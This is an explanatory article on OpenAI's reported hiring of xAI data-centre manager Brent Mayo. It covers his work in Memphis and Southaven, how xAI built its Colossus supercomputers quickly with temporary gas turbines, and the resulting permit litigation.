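# OpenAI's hiring of xAI executive Brent Mayo

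## What was reported about the hire

In July 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had hired Brent Mayo. He had helped build the data centres that xAI, Elon Musk's artificial intelligence company, owns in and around Memphis, Tennessee. By late August other outlets had reported that Mayo was running OpenAI's build-and-delivery programme, which turns chosen sites into finished data centres.

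The hiring of Mayo, a construction manager, drew attention because xAI had built so quickly in Memphis. Gardizy's *How Elon Musk's Supercomputer Freaked Out AI Rivals* describes a propeller plane flying repeatedly over xAI's building, a former appliance factory, while its passengers took photographs on a "secret reconnaissance mission". According to Gardizy, xAI's speed stunned its rivals and fed a race among OpenAI and others to build ever larger sites. News of the hire therefore came with the suggestion that OpenAI may have gained some of xAI's ability to build quickly.

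### The companies and the basic terms

OpenAI and xAI both train large AI models and sell access to them, xAI mainly through its chatbot, Grok. Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and is now one of its main competitors through xAI. xAI has been part of SpaceX, his rocket company, since February 2026, so some reports describe people who leave xAI as leaving SpaceX.

Both companies depend on compute, the computing capacity used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from chips called GPUs (graphics processing units), and a large site holds 100,000 or more of them. LatestLY, citing WIRED, reported that Colossus, xAI's group of supercomputers in and around Memphis, had over 200,000 GPUs by July 2025. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026.

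Companies usually state the size of a data centre by the electrical power it can draw, in megawatts or gigawatts. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. When OpenAI announced Stargate, its data centre programme with Oracle, SoftBank and other partners, in January 2025, the plan was for 10 gigawatts over four years at a cost of $500 billion, as TechRadar's *OpenAI data center chief leaves the company as exec exodus continues* recounts. Plans have grown a good deal since. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*, reported a lease on a single campus of that size. (A later figure for OpenAI's Ohio project with the same developer, from Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation to a former xAI*, is 8 gigawatts.)

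Build and delivery starts after a site is chosen and ends when the building has power, has passed its tests and is ready for chips. The work includes permits, an electricity supply, construction and cooling. Other people normally choose the site, raise the money, buy the chips and run the computers afterwards. The head of build and delivery therefore strongly influences a project's timetable, though a late grid connection or a shortage of chips can still delay it.

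Others had moved from xAI to OpenAI before Mayo. Kyle Kosic, a co-founder of xAI who oversaw its infrastructure, went to OpenAI in mid-2024, according to Fortune (2026). In July 2025 OpenAI hired two more infrastructure engineers from xAI, Uday Ruddarraju and Mike Dalton, who had both worked on Colossus. OpenAI therefore had people with first-hand experience of Colossus a full year before the report about Mayo. Recruitment has continued since Mayo's arrival and has spread to sales. Forlini (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had hired Brian McCarthy from SpaceX as its VP of worldwide sales.

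### The job at OpenAI

Three later accounts reported that Mayo held the same post. *OpenAI’s Head Of Data Centers Chris Malone Departs Amid Leadership Changes* (Oladimeji, 2026) reported on 26 August that he "now heads data center build and delivery". TechRadar described him as running "the build-and-delivery program". On 17 October, a short Chinese news item from TMTPost (钛媒体), *OpenAI再度挖角SpaceX AI领域核心销售负责人*, reported that he was in charge of data centre construction and delivery.

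The three reports agree on Mayo's job, but none gives a source for it or cites the Journal's July report. 钛媒体 says only "reportedly". Their wording is so similar that they probably share a single origin, perhaps the Journal or an online profile of Mayo's own. If so, together they are little stronger as evidence than one report.

The reports also differ in accuracy. TechRadar counted three executives who had taken over parts of the data centre job, including Mayo and Ruddarraju, "plus an unnamed CTO for computing capacity". This counted Ruddarraju twice, because he was the unnamed chief technology officer, as Constantin reported in October. Oladimeji had already identified him correctly in August, which is some reason to trust that account on Mayo as well.

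Two other reports on the same management changes do not mention Mayo: The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms its data centre chief left as it pivots to leasing*, which covers the division of the old job in August, and Constantin's report that Ruddarraju had taken charge of both compute and infrastructure on 14 October. Constantin does report that the business leaders under the outgoing head were keeping their jobs, and three days later 钛媒体 still described Mayo as holding his. So there is no sign that the October change displaced him.

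### His rank at xAI

Reports differ on how senior Mayo was at xAI, which partly determines how much OpenAI gained by hiring him. Oladimeji calls him a "former xAI executive". Hardiman (2025), in *XAI exec addresses jobs, controversy, skepticism and Elon Musk*, an article for the local newspaper The Daily Memphian, calls him "a key executive". Theo Wayt's profile for The Information is headlined *How an Ex-Oilman Became the Face of Elon Musk's Supercomputers*, and its introduction describes Mayo as "critical" to Musk's ambition to crush OpenAI. 钛媒体 gives him a lower rank, as xAI's former senior manager for data centre construction and infrastructure.

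Journalists use "executive" without meaning a specific rank. Hardiman used it when reporting Mayo's talk to a group of Memphis residents about xAI's possible plans for a former gas plant in nearby Southaven. Wayt's profile opens with Mayo at Memphis City Hall, conveying Musk's displeasure at local opposition. Both accounts are good evidence that xAI trusted Mayo to speak for it in difficult settings and that he knew what Musk wanted, but much weaker evidence about who planned the construction, ordered the equipment or set the schedule.

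"Senior manager" is more specific and reads like a formal job title. In American technology companies it usually ranks below director and vice-president. 钛媒体 also contrasts Mayo, a senior manager, with Ruddarraju, xAI's former head of infrastructure engineering, in the same sentence. But the title is a Chinese rendering of an English one, in a brief item with no named source, and a young company may give a very large job to someone with a modest title.

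The descriptions can all be true, since a senior manager can be the public face of a project and also very important to it. But the lower title, if accurate, suggests that Mayo did not run all of xAI's infrastructure.

### What OpenAI has confirmed

OpenAI's statements in August concerned the staffing changes around Mayo's hiring. According to The Next Web, a spokesperson confirmed to Bloomberg that Chris Malone, the head of data centres, had left. The company also gave CNBC a statement about a reorganisation of its infrastructure staff. In a Chinese translation in 凤凰网's *在职约17个月：曝OpenAI数据中心负责人马隆已离职* (2026), OpenAI praises its data centre team's experience, clear leadership and technical expertise without naming anyone.

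It is also unclear which reorganisation OpenAI meant. In 凤凰网's translation of the statement, the company had reorganised "recently", while Outlook Business, also citing CNBC, gives "Earlier this year". The second wording would fit March, when, according to Oladimeji, OpenAI split its compute and infrastructure operations into three teams. That was about four months before the Journal's report on Mayo. With either wording, the statement does not confirm that Mayo works at OpenAI.

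OpenAI has been more open about other recruits from xAI. Its spokesperson Hannah Wong publicly welcomed Ruddarraju, Dalton and two other new engineers in July 2025. When Mike Liberatore, xAI's former finance chief, joined that September, a spokesperson gave CFO Dive his title, start date and manager's name. The August and October coverage contains no comparable statement from OpenAI about Mayo. Little can be concluded from this, because in August OpenAI also declined to name its chief technology officer for compute, who, according to Constantin, had held the post since July.

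The only remaining evidence for the hire is the Journal's report, and the accounts of Mayo's job are unsourced. Faridi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Data Center Chief Departs Amid Latest Leadership Shake-Up* that the Journal's August story about Malone relied on anonymous sources and that several outlets then confirmed it. This makes the Journal's reporting on OpenAI's data centre staff more credible, though it does not verify the story about Mayo. The hire is very probably real, and the build-and-delivery job likely is too, but the exact limits of that job are much less certain.

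None of the three accounts that place Mayo at OpenAI gives his pay, his starting date, his manager or the terms on which he left xAI, and none quotes him on why he moved. He was evidently still speaking for xAI in mid-July 2025, when Hardiman wrote, and the Journal had him at OpenAI a year later, but it is unclear whether he went straight from one company to the other. Nobody has reported that Ruddarraju recruited him, although the two men's time at xAI overlapped and Ruddarraju was promoted in the same month as the report.

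### The argument that gives the hire its interest

The thought that OpenAI has acquired some of xAI's speed is an inference, and none of this coverage sets it out in full. Reconstructed, it concludes that the hire gives OpenAI some of xAI's building speed, and it rests on six premises:

1. Mayo had a large part in the speed with which xAI built in Memphis.
2. Other companies can reproduce the causes of that speed in other places.
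3. OpenAI needs to build faster.
4. Mayo has enough authority at OpenAI to bring that about.
5. His know-how, the practical skill and judgment that a person carries from job to job, moves with him.
6. OpenAI may lawfully use what he knows.

Each of these could be false even if the others are true. Mayo may have spent much of his time at xAI dealing with Memphis politicians while other people planned the construction. Or he may have been central to the planning, but xAI may have been fast for reasons that an employee can't bring to a new company, such as an owner willing to spend heavily and decide alone, or an empty factory in the right place.

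The Next Web, citing the Journal, reported in August that OpenAI was reviving projects in which it would lease entire facilities. A landlord handles much of the building work at a leased facility, so hiring a fast builder helps OpenAI less there than on a site it develops itself. Even on a site OpenAI develops, Mayo may have to wait for an electricity company, a lender or his own superiors.

Some of what Mayo knows may be useful only alongside the colleagues and contractors he worked with in Memphis. Some may be xAI's trade secrets, which are information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. OpenAI could not freely use those.

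Six premises can each look reasonable and still lead to a doubtful conclusion. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 per cent. That figure is only an illustration, because the premises are not independent. If Mayo really did direct the work in Memphis, he would also have more know-how to bring with him. The premises can also be partly true, and the conclusion covers only *some* of xAI's speed. Partly true premises might still support a modest version, in which OpenAI saves a few weeks or months on the sites Mayo runs.

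## Brent Mayo's work at xAI

Mayo came to xAI from the oil industry. The Information describes him as a Texan who went, "over the past few years", from working on oil rigs in Dubai and South Korea to building supercomputers. South Korea produces almost no oil, but its shipyards build many of the world's drilling rigs, so his work there was probably closer to construction than to drilling. If so, the experience was relevant, since rig builders also have to fit a lot of power and cooling equipment into a structure by a deadline. The profile's one-sentence introduction mentions no earlier data centre job, but it could easily have left one out.

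Mayo was part of xAI's Memphis project from its public beginning. ProPublica reports that the Greater Memphis Chamber, the city's main business association, announced xAI's arrival in June 2024 on a web page headed by a photograph of Mayo among chamber employees. By December, Surrett (2024) called him xAI's "top Memphis executive" in *Elon Musk’s xAI poised to invest billions of dollars in Memphis supercomputer*.

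Official letters suggest that Mayo's formal rank at xAI was higher than "senior manager", the title given in the Chinese report on his move to OpenAI. Wittenberg (2025), in *Enviros appeal permit for Musk's xAI turbines*, also called him Senior Manager for Infrastructure when reporting a talk he gave on 15 July 2025. But two weeks later a Mississippi regulator addressed him as Vice President of Operations, and so did Cohen (2026), the congressman for Memphis, in a letter the following February. Officials tend to copy a title from the recipient's own correspondence, so Mayo probably used this one himself. xAI may have promoted him in July 2025, or he may have had two titles at once.

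The letters also help to date his departure. Cohen wrote to him at xAI's Memphis address on 25 February 2026. *XAI sidelines major water reuse project as IPO looms* (Wittenberg and Willson, 2026) still described him as xAI's site manager in early May, although he did not answer the reporters' emails. If he still worked there then, he moved to OpenAI within about three months, with little or no time between the two jobs.

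### Temporary power in Southaven

The best evidence that Mayo himself affected xAI's pace concerns electricity for Colossus II, xAI's second Memphis data centre. xAI planned a gas-fired power station for it just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, and a company named MZX Tech bought the site in July 2025. The NAACP's *Notice of Intent to Sue for Violations of the Clean Air Act* (2026), a letter from the civil rights organisation to xAI, lists Mayo as MZX Tech's "Manager and Authorized Signatory", so he could sign for the site's owner as well as speak for xAI.

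A permanent power station needs an air permit before construction starts, and getting one takes time. On 25 July Mayo emailed the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality to say that xAI would bring in temporary turbines and run them before the permit arrived, which the company believed the rules allowed. The department agreed four days later. In his reply to Mayo, *Determination on Portable Gas-Fired Combustion Turbines*, Whitlock (2025), the head of the department's air division, writes that the turbines need no permit as long as each stays on a trailer and leaves the site within twelve months. He also "implores" Mayo to keep emissions down because the county's air is already poor, and asks him to report any extra pollution controls.

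The first turbines reached the site on 1 August, a week after Mayo's email. The NAACP argues that xAI still needed permits for them, but the department's letter allowed the company to start work while the permanent station was only a plan.

Whitlock also relied on a meeting with the company, and Mayo's email gave no figures for the number, model or output of the turbines. The department got those figures over the following months from Shannon Lynn of Trinity Consultants, a firm working for xAI, as the plan grew from 16 turbines to 27. Mayo made the request and had the authority to make it, while a specialist handled the technical case. The episode shows that he could get a quick answer from a regulator, but it is harder to know whether another xAI manager would have waited longer.

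### The City Hall meeting and the water recycling plant

The most detailed account of Mayo at work describes a meeting in February 2025 on the top floor of Memphis City Hall. The Information calls it "a peace summit of sorts". A handful of local politicians and environmental activists sat on one side, and Mayo and the mayor, Paul Young, sat on the other. Two people in the room said Mayo gave a speech full of expletives. He told the group that Musk was upset by the amount of local opposition to Colossus and so wanted to scrap a plan to cool its computers with recycled wastewater.

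This was a serious threat in Memphis because the city's only source of drinking water is the Memphis Sand Aquifer, a body of underground water. xAI was buying that water from the local utility, Memphis Light, Gas and Water (MLGW), to help cool its chips. The recycling plant would use treated sewage instead. According to the Tennessee Department of Environment and Conservation's *Fact Sheet on Water Quality State Operating Permit SOP-24025* (2025), it would take up to 13.5 million gallons a day from a nearby city treatment works, clean it further and pipe it to three users: xAI, a gas-fired power station belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), and a Nucor steel mill. Engineers told the television station WREG that this would cut the amount drawn from the aquifer by about 9 per cent.

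MLGW had been designing such a plant "long before xAI arrived", its chief executive, Doug McGowen, told Wittenberg and Willson, and xAI offered to build it "because we asked them to". xAI could also raise the money faster than the city could. No law or contract required the company to finish the plant, so a threat to drop it was serious.

xAI also needed something from the city that month. It wanted to buy 13 acres of city land for the plant, and early in February the council put off its vote after several members voiced distrust of Musk and the company, as Hardiman, in *Proposed xAI water plant is the ‘right thing to do’*, reported. Mayo was much more conciliatory with the council than he was at the meeting upstairs. xAI could have built on land it already owned, he said, but wanted to go through the public process. He promised to do "everything in my power" to get the plant through and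 added, "I want Memphis to win." The council approved the sale for $820,000 that February and finalised it on 18 March by nine votes to one, according to The Tri-State Defender.

Both performances may have helped xAI get the land, though nobody has shown that the threat changed any votes. The City Hall account shows who had the power to cancel the plant, and Musk used some of that power a year later.

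A photograph in Hardiman's *XAI water recycling plant on indefinite pause* shows Mayo throwing dirt alongside the heads of MLGW and TVA at the plant's groundbreaking in October 2025. Work stopped in April 2026. Mark Carroll, xAI's project manager for the plant, said the decision surprised him because the company had spent millions and had a warehouse of custom-built equipment ready to install. Musk wrote that xAI needed to finish its second data centre first. McGowen hinted at a different reason, telling local television that MLGW had estimated about $200 million from the first conversation, while "the xAI team was optimistic" that it could build the plant for $80 million.

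By June 2026 Michael Nicolls, president of Musk's merged AI business, had promised that xAI would resume construction of the wastewater-treatment plant by the end of March 2027, according to the Memphis Flyer. McGowen told Wastewater Digest that work could not restart at once because the original engineers were no longer involved and xAI had to assemble a new design team. On 20 November city officials confirmed that construction would restart in January, according to The Daily Memphian's *After delays, officials confirm construction of SpaceXSI’s wastewater-treatment plant will resume* (SpaceXSI is the paper's name for xAI). xAI had originally expected the plant to be running in 2026.

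Mayo publicly championed the plant, which is a poor example of xAI's speed. It would be unfair to blame him for the delay, because Carroll managed the project and Musk gave the reason for the pause. But the delay suggests that xAI built quickly when Musk made a project a priority, and that Mayo's support was not enough to keep a project moving when Musk did not.

### Speaking for xAI

Mayo sometimes announced plans publicly before xAI had secured what they required. At the chamber's annual luncheon in December 2024, he said that Colossus would expand over the next two years to as many as one million Nvidia chips, and that xAI would not seek tax incentives for it. Mathews (2025) reported in *Memphis warns it may not be able to power Elon Musk’s lofty...* that MLGW was then still working to meet the company's first requests for power.

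He said less about plans that were likely to meet opposition. In his July 2025 talk to the Rotary Club of Memphis, he said that for power at the second site, "we are copying and pasting what we did" at the first, where xAI had relied on gas turbines. He was vaguer about the former gas plant in Southaven, saying "(Everything) is still on the table," according to Hardiman. Ten days later he sent the email about temporary turbines there. His answer may have been accurate at the time, but it gave people in Southaven little warning of a project that was about to start.

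Residents' main complaint about Mayo himself concerns a health department hearing in April 2025, where many people came to object to pollution from the turbines. He read a statement saying that xAI planned to meet the highest emissions standards, wanted to "strengthen the fabric of the community" and, according to Fortune (2025), expected the data centre to bring in more than $100 million in tax revenue by the following year. He left before the public comments began. ProPublica calls the hearing the community's "lone chance to hear from xAI in person". This overlooks his appearances before the council, but it is fair for anyone who wanted to ask him about air quality.

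Council member Yolanda Cooper-Sutton told Mayo in February 2025, "Your boss doesn't do good business," before a colleague muted her microphone, according to the Memphis Flyer. Another member, Pearl Eva Walker, said that no one had told the council how to respond to the public's objections. A year later, Cohen was still asking Mayo for basic facts, including a full list of the turbines and their permits, and complained that key details had "emerged late in the development process".

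Southaven residents have complained about xAI more than about Mayo. One man who lives near the turbines told Mississippi Today in 2025 that the noise was going to drive him crazy and that he had contacted the police and the mayor. The mayor, Darren Musselwhite, replied that most of it was construction noise that would end within days, and passed on xAI's assurance that it would make any necessary adjustments. The company is still making adjustments. In December 2026, The Daily Memphian's *Southaven mayor says SpaceXSI will cut turbines, build 64-foot wall* reported plans to cut the number of turbines to 12 by the end of the year, after a connection to the TVA grid.

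Mayo's work at xAI could be relevant to OpenAI, whose projects also need local consent. He got land and a favourable ruling on turbines, but he left behind a good deal of distrust, which may cause problems for a company that expects to spend years in the same county.

### Who else made xAI fast

xAI has claimed the speed of its first build for the company as a whole. Others had told it to expect 24 months, it writes in xAI's *Building the Future of Intelligence in Memphis*, but it "took the project into our own hands" and finished in four. Almost all the dated evidence of what Mayo did comes from December 2024 or later, when the first part of Colossus was already running. He was there for the build that made xAI's reputation, but it is much less clear what he decided during it.

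Others can also claim some of the credit. The chamber did much to bring xAI to Memphis, set up a five-member team to offer the company "round-the-clock concierge service", and managed its public relations, so Mayo had help even in the role he is best known for. MLGW and TVA worked on the grid supply. Uday Ruddarraju, who has since moved to OpenAI, ran infrastructure at xAI, according to Constantin. Engineers had to make the chips work together as one machine after the building was ready. Musk supplied the money and set the priorities.

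xAI also appears to have divided construction management among several people. It advertised in Memphis for a *Construction Manager (Mechanical)* to coordinate contractors and suppliers, keep the work on schedule, control design changes and see the building through its final tests. That manager would report to a "central construction leadership". This was not Mayo's post, and the advertisement doesn't show how xAI divided the work in 2024.

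The first premise is therefore partly true. Mayo clearly helped xAI get land and permission to generate power, and delays in either can hold up a data centre for months. The evidence that he directed construction is weaker, mostly his job titles and The Information's description of him as "building supercomputers". Directing construction is also the larger part of the job OpenAI has reportedly given him.

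## How xAI built its Memphis data centres so quickly

xAI's reputation for speed rests largely on one number. On 2 September 2024 Musk announced that the first Colossus cluster, of 100,000 GPUs, had come online over the weekend. "From start to finish, it was done in 122 days," he wrote, in a post that Fortune (2024) quoted. A former xAI manager can help OpenAI build at anything like that pace only if xAI's methods work in other places. Some of them do, but xAI also had an empty factory, a helpful state regulator and an owner willing to risk a lawsuit to save time.

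### The first Colossus build

xAI did not put up the building. On 22 March 2024 it leased a closed Electrolux appliance factory in southwest Memphis with 785,000 square feet of floor space (about 73,000 square metres), according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, a long account of the sites and their finances. The 122 days cover the work of turning this shell into a supercomputer. NVIDIA, which made the chips, uses the same figure for the "supporting facility" and the computer together, so the count includes power and cooling equipment as well as the machines.

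Neither Musk nor NVIDIA says when the 122 days began. Counted from the lease, they end on 22 July 2024, and Measured AI reports that Colossus began operating that month. But according to Musk's post, the 100,000 chips came online at the end of August, more than 160 days after the lease. So the 122 days either began around the start of May, when xAI had already held the building for several weeks, or ended when the first part of the cluster began work. Even from the lease to the end of August, the project took less than six months, which is very fast.

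Setting up the computers took little of that time. According to NVIDIA, training began 19 days after the first rack (the cabinet that holds the servers) rolled onto the floor. If xAI's count ended when training began, workers spent roughly the first 103 days getting the building ready for computers. Mayo now reportedly manages this kind of build-and-delivery work at OpenAI.

Cooling was a large part of how xAI built so quickly. Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, and the first cluster used about 130 megawatts. xAI removed the heat at each rack, whereas older data centres mostly cool the air in the room. Coolant runs through metal plates on the GPUs, and a liquid-cooled coil in the rack's rear door cools the air the servers blow out. The racks therefore add almost no heat to the hall, so the old factory did not need a huge new air-conditioning system. Outside, xAI combined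 cooling towers with chillers, some of them rented, and took water from an existing main with spare capacity.

Each rack held 64 GPUs in eight identical servers, so the first cluster needed almost 1,600 racks. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* (2026), an article written partly with AI, argues that the rack had replaced the room as the "unit of design" and that xAI planned from the start to repeat the pattern. Crews get faster when they install the same thing hundreds of times, and some can start in one hall while others finish another.

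The racks then had to work as one computer. During training, GPUs constantly exchange results, and a slow connection can leave thousands of them idle. xAI linked them with NVIDIA's version of Ethernet, the ordinary networking standard, and gave each GPU its own 400-gigabit connection. NVIDIA reports that the network maintained 95 per cent data throughput, though this is a supplier's figure for its own product. Any large customer can buy the same equipment.

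xAI then added another 100,000 GPUs in about 92 days. The first build was evidently not a fluke, although the second stage had the advantage of a working site.

xAI's build time is usually compared with the 24 months that, by xAI's own account, others had told it to expect. NVIDIA gives the usual time as "many months to years". A two-year schedule would normally include constructing the building and waiting for a permanent electricity supply, whereas xAI had the building on the first day and used temporary power. Its first large grid supply, of 150 megawatts, arrived on 1 May 2025, a little over 13 months after the lease. Comparing those 13 months with the 24 is fairer, and the result is still impressive. But this comparison understates xAI's speed in one respect, because Colossus was already training models for most of the 13 months.

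### Time to power

A data centre's time to power is the time from choosing a site to having electricity for its computers. A grid connection can make it very long because several organisations have to act in turn. In Memphis, xAI applied to MLGW, the city's utility, which buys its electricity from TVA. Engineers studied whether the existing lines could carry the load and found that one needed $1.7 million of improvements. xAI built a new substation for about $35 million, which it recovers through rebates on its bills. TVA's board, which must vote on any request above 100 megawatts, approved the first 150 megawatts in November 2024, and the substation began supplying them six months later. The board approved up to 150 more in February 2026.

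Gas turbines allowed xAI to start long before the utilities had finished their work. A gas turbine is essentially a jet engine that drives a generator, and some models come on trailers. xAI had up to 18 at the Electrolux site in June and July 2024. A company using turbines still needs a gas supply and space for them, but it doesn't have to wait for a substation.

xAI uses Megapacks, container-sized batteries made by Tesla, to steady the load on its turbines. GPUs in a training run start and stop calculating together, so the site's demand can jump by 10 to 20 megawatts several times a second, according to Musk. Such swings can destabilise a generator. The Megapacks discharge during the peaks and recharge during the dips.

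The batteries also helped xAI to get grid power sooner. TVA was at risk of missing its targets for spare capacity, so xAI agreed to cut its demand by 50 to 80 per cent when the grid was under strain, perhaps four or five times a year for two to four hours. Mayo said publicly that xAI would leave the grid entirely at such times and run on Megapacks. The first site, now called Colossus 1, has more than 240 of them. At about 3.9 megawatt-hours each, they could run 300 megawatts of computers for around three hours, roughly as long as one of these cuts. Measured AI credits the agreement with getting xAI its first 150 megawatts less than a year after it asked. Critics reply that xAI can run its gas turbines during a cut, which would not improve local air quality.

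xAI had a financial incentive to build quickly. The energy-data firm Cleanview estimates that AI data centres can bring in $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt, according to *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* (Gaffney, 2026). That is more than $100 million a month for a 130-megawatt cluster. xAI did not earn that sum directly in 2024, because it was training its own models rather than renting out capacity, but the estimate shows why a company would pay heavily to start a year early.

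Fuel costs little compared with the revenue. These turbines burn very roughly 10 million BTU of gas per megawatt-hour. At an assumed gas price of $4 per million BTU, a gigawatt of turbines running all year would use about $350 million of fuel, against Cleanview's figure of $10 billion or more in revenue. The equipment costs more than the fuel. In April 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy about $2 billion of mobile turbines, and Measured AI values the Megapacks across all the sites at around $1 billion.

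Neighbours also live with noise and pollution from the turbines. Gaffney compares the noise at Southaven to a plane that is always taking off, and reports that a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle it. The children of Taylor Logsdon, a nearby resident, say it keeps them awake at night. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog. According to Lockwood's notes on Colossus, the region had already exceeded federal air-quality limits in each of the three years before 2024.

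### Colossus 2 and Southaven

xAI powered its second data centre almost entirely with turbines. On 26 February 2025 it bought a warehouse in the Whitehaven district of Memphis and two neighbouring sites. MLGW supplied the data centre with only about half a megawatt, and the rest came from turbines that xAI began installing at Southaven that August.

xAI says workers installed the first 110,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 in 91 days and the next 110,000 in 64. But the building came online only in January 2026, more than ten months after xAI bought it, so the 91 days must leave out much of the preparation. xAI probably spent part of the year waiting for power, chips or both.

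xAI got the third building running faster. It acquired a former GXO Logistics warehouse in Southaven on 19 December 2025 and had it running by the end of March 2026. The warehouse is a few hundred feet from Colossus 2 and less than a mile from the power station, so xAI could extend its existing facilities, which a company starting in a new county could not do.

xAI also appears to have built cheaply. An early draft of SpaceX's stock-market filing put the first two clusters at Colossus 2 at $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the industry benchmark, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. SpaceX removed the figure from later versions. It is hard to know what it covered, especially since xAI rents many of its turbines through a joint venture with Solaris Energy Infrastructure.

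By the end of March 2026 the three buildings had about a gigawatt of computing power, with more than 300 megawatts at Colossus 1, 450 at Colossus 2 and 250 at the third. Heffernan's *Musk and Colossus* (2026) reports that in September the research group Epoch AI estimated 1.29 gigawatts and 670,000 AI chips. Measured AI had earlier counted about 770,000 chips, so outside estimates of the number are rough. A month after Epoch AI's estimate, Heffernan's *SpaceX* (2026) put the capacity at 1.4 gigawatts and reported that the company aimed to reach 10 gigawatts by the end of 2027.

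### The dispute over the turbines

The legal trouble began at the first site. In March 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit law firm, counted about 35 turbines there from the air, with a combined capacity of some 421 megawatts. Most had no permit. The centre estimated that the turbines could emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, and called the site the largest industrial source of these gases in Memphis. It demanded fines of $25,000 a day. xAI began removing the temporary turbines around May, as grid power arrived, and obtained a permit for 15 permanent ones.

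Those 15 turbines may together emit no more than 87 tons a year. Per megawatt, that is roughly a tenth of the centre's estimate for the temporary fleet, because the permanent turbines have catalytic equipment that removes most of the nitrogen oxides. So a company can run gas turbines on site with far less pollution than xAI's critics describe if it obtains the controls and the permit first. But that takes time, and xAI used turbines to save time.

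xAI then built up a much larger temporary fleet at Southaven. The emissions figures below are from Kim Laufenberg, an expert for the NAACP, and give what the turbines could emit, which may be well above what they did emit.

| 2026 | Temporary turbines at Southaven | Potential nitrogen oxides, tons a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 27 | 1,733 |
| 14 April | 33 | 2,508 |
| 15 May | 57 | 5,301 |
| June | 59 | no estimate |
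| July | 69 | no estimate |

For comparison, Laufenberg put Memphis International Airport at 1,077 tons. In May, only 14 of the 57 turbines had catalytic equipment. According to Gaffney, the July count came from Mississippi's regulators and was more than double the number the company had previously acknowledged. Gaffney puts the fleet's capacity at about 1,775 megawatts.

In March 2026, Mississippi issued a permit for 41 permanent turbines, which xAI had not finished installing. They have a total capacity of about 1.2 gigawatts and potential emissions of 423 tons a year. According to Laufenberg, the 41 turbines include none of the 57 temporary ones.

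The Clean Air Act, the main US law on air pollution, requires a major new source to have a permit before it is built or run. xAI argued that its turbines were exempt because they were mobile and temporary, and the state regulator had agreed in its July 2025 letter to Mayo. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the NAACP's side replied that each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long. The federal Environmental Protection Agency also took the view that such turbines need permits. Nearly two weeks later, a thermal drone camera recorded some of the turbines running at Southaven, according to *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*, a page by Earthjustice, one of the groups that represent the NAACP.

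The NAACP sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026, asking the court to stop the unpermitted turbines, order pollution controls and impose penalties. It later requested a preliminary injunction to halt the turbines while the case continues, saying that xAI had responded to the suit by adding more of them, according to Earthjustice's *NAACP Asks Court for Emergency Action to Stop Illegal Air Pollution*.

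On 15 June the Justice Department asked to join the case and have it dismissed. The Pentagon told the court that the data centre was critical to national security and that the military had used Grok to fire thousands of missiles in the Iran war, according to *DOJ intervenes on behalf of xAI in data center gas turbine lawsuit* (DiGangi, 2026). On 19 October the court ruled that the department could join the case but not end it, because the Clean Air Act gives the government no right to "unilaterally dismiss a citizen suit" (quoted in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court*, Earthjustice, 2026). By 24 October the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, seeking a declaration that it has that right, according to *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI* (Moltzen, 2026).

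xAI lost its own motion to dismiss on 30 October. Judge Debra Brown held that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under the federal rules that Mississippi has adopted. She also rejected xAI's arguments that the NAACP had no right to sue and that suits by citizens' groups are unconstitutional. The company had said that it relied on the regulator's letter. Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its position but said that the court was not bound by it, according to Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*.

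The court has not yet decided whether xAI broke the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026), but xAI has lost its main defence on the permits, at least for now. Neither October ruling, as reported, settled the request for an injunction. The penalty can reach $124,426 a day for each violation, so a single violation lasting a year would cost at most about $45 million. If the court counted 27 turbines separately, the maximum for a year would exceed $1.2 billion. Courts can award much less, and xAI's reliance on the regulator may count in its favour.

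Meanwhile, xAI is removing the turbines. In August 2026 it said that all 69 would go within about a year (Morales, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will remove all 69 of its unpermitted turbine power*), and by the end of that month it had shut down 11 (Bennett, 2026, *SpaceXAI says 11 turbines shut down at Southaven facility*). The first had arrived on 1 August 2025, so any that had stayed since then would have exceeded even the regulator's twelve-month exemption. Under the company's much faster December plan, only 12 would remain by the end of the year, now that it has a TVA connection. An injunction would then matter less, though xAI could still owe penalties for past use of the turbines.

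Residents have filed a separate proposed class action against xAI and SpaceX over the noise, claiming that the power station lowers the value of their homes and their quality of life, according to Law360's *xAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*. The companies have asked the court to throw out several of the claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories", according to Law360's *xAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

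### What another company could copy

The most useful skill a manager could bring from xAI is probably knowing how to sequence work. The company worked on power, cooling and computers at the same time, and rented equipment so that one late item wouldn't hold up the rest. A manager who has done this knows which jobs can overlap and which temporary fixes cause trouble later. Experience handling contractors would also be useful. In Memphis, xAI used Darana Hybrid, a midsize Ohio contractor, to submit many of its electrical, mechanical and plumbing permits, and someone had to choose that firm and keep it on schedule.

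The standard rack design would also work elsewhere, but OpenAI hardly needs Mayo for that, because NVIDIA, Dell and Supermicro sell the equipment to anyone who can pay. According to Data Center Frontier, Supermicro even sponsored a video tour of Colossus, which Musk and his team reviewed before its release. OpenAI hardly needs Mayo to copy the agreement to cut demand at busy times either, since any company can offer a utility the same deal if it buys enough batteries.

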